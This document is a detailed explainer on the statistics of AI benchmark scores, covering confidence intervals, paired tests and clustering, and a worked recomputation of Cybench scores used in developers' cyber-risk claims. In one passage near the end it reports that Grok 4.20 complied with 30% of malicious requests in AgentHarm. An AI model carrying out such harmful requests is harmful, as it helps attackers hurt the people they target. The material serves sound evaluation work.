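For one run of n pass-or-fail tasks with a score of p, the standard error from both kinds of noise is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the developer averages R runs, the formula becomes

SE = √((V + W/R)/n)

Here V is the variance of the success rates pᵢ across tasks, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance between attempts at the same task. V and W add up to p(1 − p). Running each task more times reduces only W's contribution to the variance of the score.

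Miller considers a case where the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. With 198 tasks, the standard error falls from 3.6 points with one run to 2.5 with four, and never goes below 2.1. The gain can be smaller in practice. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that on its coding benchmark, repetition could shrink intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model.

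System cards rarely give V and W separately, but a reader can calculate upper limits. Attempt noise alone is at most √(p(1 − p)/(nR)), and both kinds together are at most √(p(1 − p)/n). A common mistake is to treat all nR attempts as separate tasks and use the first formula for everything. Ye cites research where this mistake made the interval about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

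Suppose two models score 91.9% and 91.3% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Their standard errors are at most 1.94 and 2.00 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.94² + 2.00²) = 2.8 points

The gap of 0.6 points is about a fifth of its standard error of 2.8 points, and its 95% interval runs from −4.9 to +6.1, so these scores don't show which model is better at this kind of question. A single run on 198 questions can't produce 91.3%, since 180 correct answers give 90.9% and 181 give 91.4%. At least that score must be an average of several runs, so the true standard error is probably a little below 2.8 points.

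### Paired tests

The calculation above treats the models as if they had taken different tests. When models attempt the same tasks, they tend to do worse on the same ones, so much of the task noise cancels out. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the models task by task, which requires item-level results.

For one run each, let a be the number of tasks that only the first model passed and b the number that only the second passed. Tasks that both passed or both failed don't affect the gap, which is (a − b)/n. Its standard error is

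√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

McNemar's test asks whether a and b differ by more than chance would explain. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (a − b)/√(a + b)

An absolute value above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. An exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and is safer when there are few disagreements.

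*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 customer-service, sales and other business tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 464 passes and Claude Opus 5 second with 459, a gap of 0.9 points. Flash passed 50 tasks that Opus failed and failed 45 that Opus passed. The formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the gap, compared with 2.2 if the models had taken separate tests. The published 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +4.3 points, and the exact p-value is 0.68, meaning that two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 to 45 about 68% of the time.

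Banerjee and colleagues then ran the whole test twice more. Flash led by 3.2 points in the second round and 2.6 in the third, which they take as support for the original ranking. The average lead across the three rounds is 2.2 points, but a t-test on the three gaps gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is only suggestive evidence that Flash is better on this test. The evidence is weaker for other business tasks, because all three rounds used the same 555 tasks.

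For models with averaged or partial-credit scores, Miller gives a formula that uses the correlation r between the models' task scores:

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

A developer that published r next to its standard errors would let readers run a paired test without seeing any individual results.

### Limits from two totals

A reader usually has only the two totals, which limit how often the models could have disagreed but don't determine it. Suppose the first model passes T₁ of n tasks and the second passes T₂, so the first leads by d = T₁ − T₂.

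1. The fewest disagreements occur when the first model passes everything the second does, plus d more tasks. There are then d disagreements.
2. The most occur when their passes overlap as little as possible. If T₁ + T₂ is at most n, there may be no overlap, which gives T₁ + T₂ disagreements.
3. If T₁ + T₂ is more than n, at least T₁ + T₂ − n tasks must be passes for both models. That leaves at most 2n − T₁ − T₂ disagreements.
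4. Dividing d by the square root of the largest and smallest possible numbers gives the range for z. Its upper end is d/√d, or √d.

The table applies this to Flash's 464 passes in the first round on CRM-Agent-Bench.

| Rival | Passes | Flash's lead | Possible disagreements | Range for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 459 | 5 | 5–187 | 0.37–2.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 439 | 25 | 25–207 | 1.74–5.00 |
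| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 422 | 42 | 42–224 | 2.81–6.48 |

Flash's lead over Haiku 4.5 is significant no matter how the passes overlap. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is significant only for some overlaps. For Opus 5, the top of the range is above 1.96, but the normal approximation isn't reliable with only five disagreements. Even if all five favoured Flash, the exact p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

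A lead of five tasks or fewer in a single run can't reach the 5% significance level, whatever the size of the benchmark. Vals AI's top three scores on SWE-bench Verified were 485, 482 and 481 out of 500, so none of the gaps between them can be significant at that level, whatever the item-level results are.

When the range for z includes 1.96, it can help to assume a typical number of disagreements between the two models. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, which implies about np(1 − p) disagreements. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed 451 tasks, so this rule predicts about 85 disagreements per pair. GPT-5.5 and Sol disagreed on 78 tasks, and Sonnet 5 disagreed with each of them on 108. For Flash and Opus 5, the rule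 predicts 78 disagreements, and the actual number is 95. For all four pairs, the rule's standard error is within about 13% of the correct one.

For Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rule gives a z of about 2.7, so Flash's lead is probably significant. The record should mark this as inferred, because it assumes the two models disagree about as much as models usually do.

### How much reruns change a score

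Vrdoljak and colleagues used the five runs per task in ExpertCrowd-SWE to calculate separate intervals for run-to-run noise and for the choice of tasks. The run-to-run intervals were between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points, while the task intervals were between ±3.3 and ±5.5. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from which tasks were in the benchmark. A leaderboard that showed only the run-to-run intervals would make its ranking look much more certain than it is.

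The ±0.4 interval for Claude Fable 5.1 is almost certainly too small. Fable's scores on the same task varied more than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. Averaging over 100 tasks and five runs gives a standard error of about 0.76 points and an interval of at least ±1.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated the ±0.4 from only five overall scores, which probably happened to fall close together. Wang warns that this method is inaccurate and recommends estimating the noise between attempts from the variation within each task.

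Wang also finds that attempt noise is usually larger than task noise, which looks like the opposite result. But this finding is for single attempts and for gaps between models in paired comparisons, where much of the task noise cancels. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE shows how both can be true. Opus leads by 3.6 points, with a paired interval from −1.4 to +9.7, so the standard error is about 2.8. Based on the run-to-run intervals, attempt noise is about 1.2 points, which leaves about 2.6 for the choice of tasks because the two add in quadrature. With one run per model instead of five, attempt noise would be √5 times as large, or about 2.8 points, slightly more than the task noise.

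Repeated runs are most useful for comparing similar models on the same tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that typical models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired, single-run comparison. Pairing, which compares the models problem by problem, reduces this to 8 points. Pairing and averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. A reader who has only the published totals can't get most of this improvement.

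### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

Miller bases standard errors on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results has a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Miller estimates that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, far more than many benchmarks in system cards contain.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the normal approximation fails on small benchmarks. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the problem was worse with fewer questions. It is most obvious when a model answers every question correctly or every question incorrectly, because p(1 − p) is then 0 and the formula gives a margin of error of zero.

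They recommend two replacements that are just as easy to use. The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian interval is based on the assumption that, before any results, every true success rate is equally likely. After s passes in n tasks, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution, which any statistics package can calculate. The table compares the methods for one run of a 30-problem mathematics contest.

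| Correct answers | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 30 | 84.4–102.3% | 78.7–98.2% | 78.6–98.0% |
| 30 of 30 | 100–100% | 88.6–100% | 88.8–99.9% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, gives a lower limit of 88.4% for the perfect score. Bowyer and colleagues find this interval wider than necessary, so it suits readers who would rather overstate the uncertainty than understate it.

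Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal formula works with thousands of questions, and they deliberately give no fixed cut-off. Wilson or Bayesian intervals are a sensible choice for any benchmark with fewer than a few hundred tasks, and for any score close to 0% or 100%. With 182 correct answers out of 198, the normal interval is 88.1% to 95.7% and the Wilson interval is 87.3% to 95.0%, so the choice matters little there. If the score is an average over several runs, n should still be the number of tasks, because using the number of attempts would leave out most of the task noise.

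The Bayesian method can also compare two totals by drawing thousands of random values from each model's Beta distribution and counting how often the first model's value is higher. For the GPQA Diamond scores of 91.9% and 91.3%, this happens about 58% of the time. The method treats the models' results as independent, so a paired analysis would usually be more precise.

### Related tasks

All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. MGSM, for example, has 250 questions translated into ten languages. A model that fails a question in one language will often fail it in the others, so the 2,500 items carry much less information than 2,500 separate questions. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM and three times as large on DROP, which has several questions about each passage.

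If the tasks come in groups of V, the standard error should be multiplied by approximately

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike results within a group are, from 0 for no more alike than any other tasks to 1 for identical. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this rule on GSM-Symbolic, in which each school mathematics problem is a template with many variants. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another. When they came from ten templates, it varied by 9.2. Intervals that ignored the grouping stayed about the same width and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

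The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. Qiu found a median ρ of 0.034 on this benchmark. Even a correlation this small matters because the projects average 42 tasks each, which makes the multiplier √(1 + 41 × 0.034), or about 1.5. The standard error of a 75% score rises from 1.9 to 3.0 points, and the projects' unequal sizes would raise it further. Much of the correlation arises because some projects have harder tasks. After Qiu adjusted for difficulty, ρ fell to 0.012, which gives a multiplier of 1.2. That is probably more accurate for a paired comparison, where difficulty largely cancels.

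This correction applies to estimates of how a model would do on other software projects, not to the question of which model is better on these 500 tasks.

### Tables with a winner in every row

Launch tables often highlight the highest score in each row, but some score has to be highest even if the models are equally good. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks, Vrdoljak and colleagues note that four leading models were within 0.9 points of one another, which is the value of a single task. In CRM-Agent-Bench's table of results by business area, GPT-5.6 Sol has the only perfect score in sales, but there are just 18 sales tasks and Flash passed 17 of them.

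Testing each benchmark separately can still produce false positives. If two equally good models are compared on 20 unrelated benchmarks, the chance that at least one gap passes the 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Counting wins can mislead too. One of the two models will win 13 or more of the 20 benchmarks about a quarter of the time, and luck remains a plausible explanation until one model wins 15.

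Holm's method adjusts p-values for the number of comparisons. It multiplies the smallest p-value by that number, the next smallest by one less, and so on. An adjusted value can't be smaller than the one before it. Vrdoljak and colleagues used it to compare Opus 5.5 with each of the other six models. The adjusted p-value was 0.20 for Astra and below 0.001 for the other five, so Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of those five but not of Astra.

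In a table with 20 rows, the largest lead must be about 3.0 standard errors to pass, instead of 2.0. On a 500-task benchmark with scores near 75%, the lead must therefore be about 5.9 points under Wang's rule, instead of 3.8. A reader who chose one benchmark before seeing the table, because it matches their intended work, can skip this correction for that row.

### Adding noise to a range

Many recomputed scores are ranges, because the developer left out tasks or reported pass@k. The width of such a range isn't random error, and nothing makes the middle more likely than the ends. The noise should therefore go outside the range, in three steps:

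1. Calculate an interval for the published figure.
2. Put both ends of that interval through the formula for the bounds.
3. Keep the lowest and highest results.

OpenAI omitted 23 tasks from SWE-bench Verified when it reported GPT-5's score of 74.9%. Counting those tasks as all failed or all solved gives a range of 71.5% to 76.1% on the full benchmark. Assuming two runs, the fewest that fit the published scores, random variation between attempts gives a standard error of at most 1.3 points on the full benchmark. Adding a margin of two standard errors, or 2.6 points, to each end widens the range to 68.9% to 78.7%.

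Treating both uncertainties as random would mean squaring half the range's width (2.3 points) and the noise margin (2.6 points), adding the squares, and taking the square root. The resulting interval, 73.8% ± 3.5, or 70.3% to 77.3%, is too narrow because it assumes that the errors will partly cancel. If GPT-5 would have failed all 23 omitted tasks, its measured score on the full set is 71.5%, and the noise margin extends the interval down to 68.9%.

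The three-step range is slightly cautious. When the range is wide compared with the noise, a true score at the bottom can fall outside it only by being below the lower end, and the reverse holds at the top. A multiplier of 1.64 is therefore enough at each end, which would give 69.3% to 78.3%. Ye's method applies the same idea to item-level results. It considers every pattern of success rates that fits the observed counts, allowing for noise, and reports the lowest and highest target values those patterns produce.

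The test should use the smallest lead that the bounds allow. For GPT-5 over o3, that is 27.7 − 23 = 4.7 tasks, or 0.9 points on the full benchmark. With two runs per model, the attempt noise in the gap could be as large as 2.0 points, so a lead that small could easily be due to chance. GPT-5's measured score is higher than o3's anywhere within the bounds, but a 0.9-point lead doesn't show that GPT-5 would lead again if OpenAI repeated the test.

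## Combining the corrections on one cyber benchmark

Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. Developers use it to judge whether a model could help with hacking, but they have counted different numbers of tasks and allowed different numbers of attempts. Leaving out a single task can move the score by up to 2.5 points.

### The record

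The three scores compared here date from April to July 2026. One comes from Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners. The other two are in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Field | Claude Mythos Preview | Muse Spark 1.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 100% | 92.9% | 0.53 |
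| Tasks counted | 35 of 40 | 40 | silent |
| Attempts per task | 10 | at least 10, inferred | silent |
| Metric | pass@1 | pass@1 (pass@10 is 97.0%) | "unguided success rate" |
| Snapshot | not stated with the score | helpful-only version | final version, by default |
| Safeguards | not stated with the score | off | off |

"Unguided" means the model gets no hints about intermediate steps, but it doesn't specify the number of attempts. The last two entries for Grok are also hard to reconcile. xAI counts refusal training among its safeguards, so a model tested before safeguards were added may not be the one xAI released.

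Meta refers readers to an appendix for sample sizes, but the appendix gives none. Computing pass@10 requires at least ten attempts per task, so ten is the safe number to enter.

### Checking the arithmetic

Meta breaks its score down by puzzle type and by difficulty, and gives the number of tasks in each group. Weighting the groups by size gives 92.9% for either breakdown, which is consistent with a total computed over all 40 tasks.

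The same table helps estimate the missing number of attempts. For the older Muse Spark 1.0, the smallest equal number of attempts per task that fits all nine group scores is 40. For Muse Spark 1.1, it is 52, which would be an odd choice. Meta more likely made about 40 attempts per task again but dropped a few, since it removes refusals and "infrequent errors" before scoring. This estimate is worth noting in the record, but the calculations below use ten attempts.

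Grok 4.20's score of 0.53 matches 21 solved tasks out of 40. A single run on 35 or 37 tasks, the two subsets Anthropic has used, can't produce that score. This weakly suggests that xAI counted all 40 tasks, but almost any score would fit either subset if xAI averaged over more runs.

Mythos Preview solved every task it tried on all ten attempts, for a score of 350 out of 350. In April, Anthropic warned that the card's new chart might not match earlier figures for older models, because it had found correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. In February, Anthropic had reported 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 37 tasks and 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Cybench*, a page of notes on the April chart, lists 0.96 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1.00 for Opus 4.6.

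The change from 37 tasks to 35 can't explain all of Opus 4.6's gain. Even if it never solved either dropped task, removing them would raise its score from 93% to at most 98.8%. The corrected grading probably explains the rest, although Anthropic may also have rerun the test. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* compares 65.4% for Muse Spark 1.0 with Opus 4.6's old February score of 93%. Opus 4.6 is well ahead with either score, but using the old one to compare it with a stronger model could put the two in the wrong order.

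### The range after each step

The order of the corrections matters. The arithmetic comes first because every later formula uses the numbers of tasks and attempts. Bounding pass@1 comes before restoring excluded tasks because a pass@k score covers only the tasks that the developer counted.

Suppose a developer reported only a pass@10 of 97.0%, on 35 of the 40 tasks. Bounding pass@1 first and then restoring the five tasks gives a range of 25.9% to 97.4%. Restoring the tasks first gives 17.2% to 97.4%, which is valid but wider than necessary because the formula spreads the five assumed failures over all 40 tasks.

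Noise comes last because it widens the ends of a finished range, as in the earlier GPT-5 example.

| After this step | Claude Mythos Preview | Muse Spark 1.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the arithmetic | 100% | 92.9% | 52.5–53.5% |
| Bound pass@1 on the counted tasks | 100% | 92.9% | 0–53.5% |
| Restore excluded tasks | 87.5–100% | 92.9% | 0–53.5%, if xAI counted all 40 |
| Add noise between attempts | 86.5–100% | 90.0–95.0% | 0–67.1%, if xAI counted all 40 |

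The last row uses Wilson intervals. For the first two models, the sample size is the number of attempts, because the intervals are meant to cover the score on these 40 tasks, not on similar ones. For Grok 4.20, the calculation assumes one result per task, which is the least informative case.

The largest source of uncertainty differs by model. For Mythos Preview, the five excluded tasks add 12.5 points to the range and noise adds one. For Muse Spark 1.1, all of the uncertainty comes from noise. For Grok 4.20, the unknown number of attempts adds more than 50 points, because its 53% score could be a pass@k with a large k. xAI could remove most of that range by stating its scoring rule.

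A reader could quote the result like this:

> According to the published figures, Claude Mythos Preview's pass@1 on all 40 Cybench tasks was between 86.5% and 100%, and Muse Spark 1.1's was between 90.0% and 95.0%, so it's unclear which model did better. If xAI counted all 40 tasks, Grok 4.20's pass@1 was at most 67%, lower than both. Each developer used its own harness.

Mythos Preview has a perfect score on the 35 tasks that Anthropic counted, so Muse Spark 1.1 can lead on the full set of 40 only by doing better on the other five. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 92.9% on the full set, which is equivalent to solving 37.2 tasks. Mythos Preview would match that by solving 2.2 of the other five, a success rate of 43%.

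OpenAI's own hacking challenges can't be added to the table because they use different tasks from Cybench. The Future of Life Institute describes their scoring as pass@12, so a reader could bound pass@1 on them but couldn't compare the result with a Cybench score. If those challenges are the only source for an OpenAI model, its Cybench entry is "not recoverable". Meta does list 100.0% on Cybench for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but doesn't say who ran that test. Elsewhere in the same document, Meta says it generally ran rival models itself, but it took their scores on another cyber benchmark from the developers.

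### Changing one assumption at a time

A sensitivity test changes one assumption, keeps the others fixed, and checks whether the conclusion changes. Of the figures below, only those in the last row include noise.

| Changed assumption | New figure | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview solves at least three of its five omitted tasks | Mythos Preview: 95.0–100% | It moves ahead of Muse Spark 1.1 |
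| Meta dropped 6% of attempts, and they count as failures | Muse Spark 1.1: 87.3% | Mythos Preview moves ahead |
| Meta published only its pass@10 | Muse Spark 1.1: 29.6–97.0% | Its order with Grok 4.20 becomes unknown |
| xAI counted only 35 tasks | Grok 4.20: 0–59.3% | None |
| The target is similar puzzles, not these 40 | Muse Spark 1.1: 80.7–97.6% | None |

The first change is plausible. Meta lists 95.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, or 38 of 40 tasks. If that score covers the full benchmark, Opus 4.8 must have solved the equivalent of at least three of the five tasks that Anthropic left out for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, a larger test of finding known software flaws, so it would probably solve three as well. After allowing for noise, its range would start at 94.0% and still overlap slightly with Muse Spark 1.1's. It is therefore fair to conclude that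 Mythos Preview is probably ahead, but that conclusion should be reported with its assumptions and the full range.

The second change seems less likely, because Meta calls its errors infrequent and a helpful-only model should seldom refuse. For Mythos Preview to come out ahead regardless of its results on the omitted tasks, 5.8% of attempts would have to have been dropped. Knowing the number of dropped attempts would settle the question.

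Grok 4.20 is harder to move out of last place by adding tasks. Its measured score could reach Muse Spark 1.1's 92.9% only if xAI had counted six tasks or fewer and Grok would have solved all the others.

The harness is a greater threat to that conclusion. Meta recalculated its scores with smaller limits on output tokens. At the smallest limit on its chart, Muse Spark 1.1 fell from 92.9% to 35.4%, while the older Muse Spark 1.0 scored 42.5%. A tight enough limit therefore reverses the order of the two models. xAI doesn't give its token limit with the Cybench score, so part of Grok 4.20's deficit could come from the test set-up, which is why the quoted finding mentions the harness.

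CyberGym, a larger benchmark, helps with the comparison that Cybench leaves open. Both developers report one attempt at each of its 1,507 tasks. Meta gives 59.0% for Muse Spark 1.1 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview, a gap of about 363 tasks, which is too large for excluded tasks or chance to explain. Meta warns that comparisons across developers are approximate because their harnesses differ, but it accepts that its model is well behind the leaders.

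Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports CyberGym scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. If each score comes from one attempt per task, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors in an unpaired test, so even with 1,507 tasks, the lead could be due to chance.

### What the result means for a safety claim

xAI argues that Grok 4.20 "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" on Cybench, and therefore that it doesn't substantially increase cybersecurity risk. The recomputed scores support the first part. The second part doesn't follow from them.

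A claim about added risk should compare the new model with models that the same attackers could already get, such as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was part of the frontier in April 2026, but the public couldn't use it, so a weaker model that anyone can use might still give an attacker something new.

A model's score without safeguards also doesn't measure its risk after release. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 52.7% on CyberGym with its safeguards off and zero with its default safeguards on. A model with a lower score but weaker refusals could be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model that refuses. xAI's card reports that Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the malicious requests in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. That figure is as relevant to the safety claim as the Cybench score.

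If an existing model has already scored 100% on Cybench, no new model can beat it, so the statement "our model does not exceed the frontier on Cybench" will be true of every future model, however dangerous. The test can still show that a model is weaker than the frontier, as it does for Grok 4.20.

Scores near the ceiling can also make very different models look similar. On the full Cybench set, Muse Spark 1.1 is at most ten points behind Mythos Preview, comparing the bottom of its range with the top of Mythos Preview's. ExploitGym has 869 tasks that ask for working attacks on known flaws. Meta reports that Muse Spark 1.1 solved five of them with a two-hour limit per task. The benchmark's team found that Mythos Preview solved 157 with the same limit, about 31 times as many. The harnesses differ, but probably not by enough to explain this gap.

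The ExploitGym row in Meta's summary table also appears to mix time limits. It lists 0.8% for Muse Spark 1.1, which matches the seven tasks that model solved with a four-hour limit, and 14.8% for GPT-5.5, which matches the 129 tasks it solved in two hours. Muse Spark 1.1's two-hour score would be 0.6%. The mismatch favours Meta's model, but by far too little to change the order. Allowing the model more time is also the cautious choice when testing for dangerous capabilities.

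The number of attempts also matters more on hard tests. Ten attempts raise Muse Spark 1.1's Cybench score by only about four points. On CyScenarioBench, which requires complete attacks across several computers, it finished only one of ten scenarios, and succeeded in just one of 20 attempts at that scenario. Its pass@20 is therefore 10% and its pass@1 is 0.5%.

These ceilings can mislead people on either side of an argument. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. A match at 100% on Cybench is not evidence that the two models are equally capable. On ExploitGym, which is more informative, Mythos Preview led by 157 to 129. New tasks can also reveal differences that a full score hides. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, but 39.0% on a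 version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

Developers have started to rely less on Cybench. Meta now uses it to screen models, and those that do well go on to harder tests. Anthropic has said that the benchmark is no longer informative enough about leading models, and Sonnet 5's card reports four other cyber tests instead. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists CyberGym and another test in its cyber section. These changes are sensible, but they leave readers with fewer recent Cybench scores to compare.

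The strength of the assurance that a model is "no more dangerous than existing models" also depends on which models exist at the time. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, so the assurance is weaker after that release than it was before. Anyone who makes or repeats the claim should name the existing model, the date and the safeguards.

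### Publishing the result and asking for the missing fact

A published recomputation should let someone else repeat it without guessing. Here is a template, filled in for Mythos Preview.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | Claude Mythos Preview, Cybench: pass@1 of 86.5–100% on all 40 tasks |
| Published score | 100% on 35 tasks, ten attempts each |
| Source | Anthropic's system card, April 2026, pages 48–49, with the date of the saved copy |
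| Corrections | Restored five excluded tasks; added a 95% interval for noise between attempts |
| Assumptions | The model might solve none or all of the five tasks; the grader made no errors on the other 35 |
| Not corrected | Harness, token limit and snapshot |
| What would change the ranking | A success rate above 43% on the five tasks would put it ahead of Muse Spark 1.1's measured score |
| Missing fact | The names of the five tasks, or the model's results on them |

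The range should come before any single estimate, because people tend to copy the first number they see.

A request to the developer works best if it asks for the fact behind the widest step, and for as little else as possible. For a score with excluded tasks, it could read:

> Your system card for [model], dated [date], gives a score of [score] on [benchmark], based on [n] of its [N] tasks. From this, we can tell only that the model's pass@1 on the full benchmark is between [low]% and [high]%. Which tasks did you leave out, and did the model attempt any of them? A list of task names would be enough. We plan to publish the range on [date] and will update it if you reply.

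For Grok 4.20, the useful details are instead how many tasks xAI counted, how many attempts it made at each, and whether one success among several attempts counted as solving the task. xAI could give all three in a sentence without revealing anything about how the model solved a puzzle.

If the developer replies, the record should mark the new fact as "stated" and give the date of the reply, since the fact won't be in the card. If the developer doesn't reply, the range stays as it is, because the lack of a reply doesn't justify assuming the lowest value.
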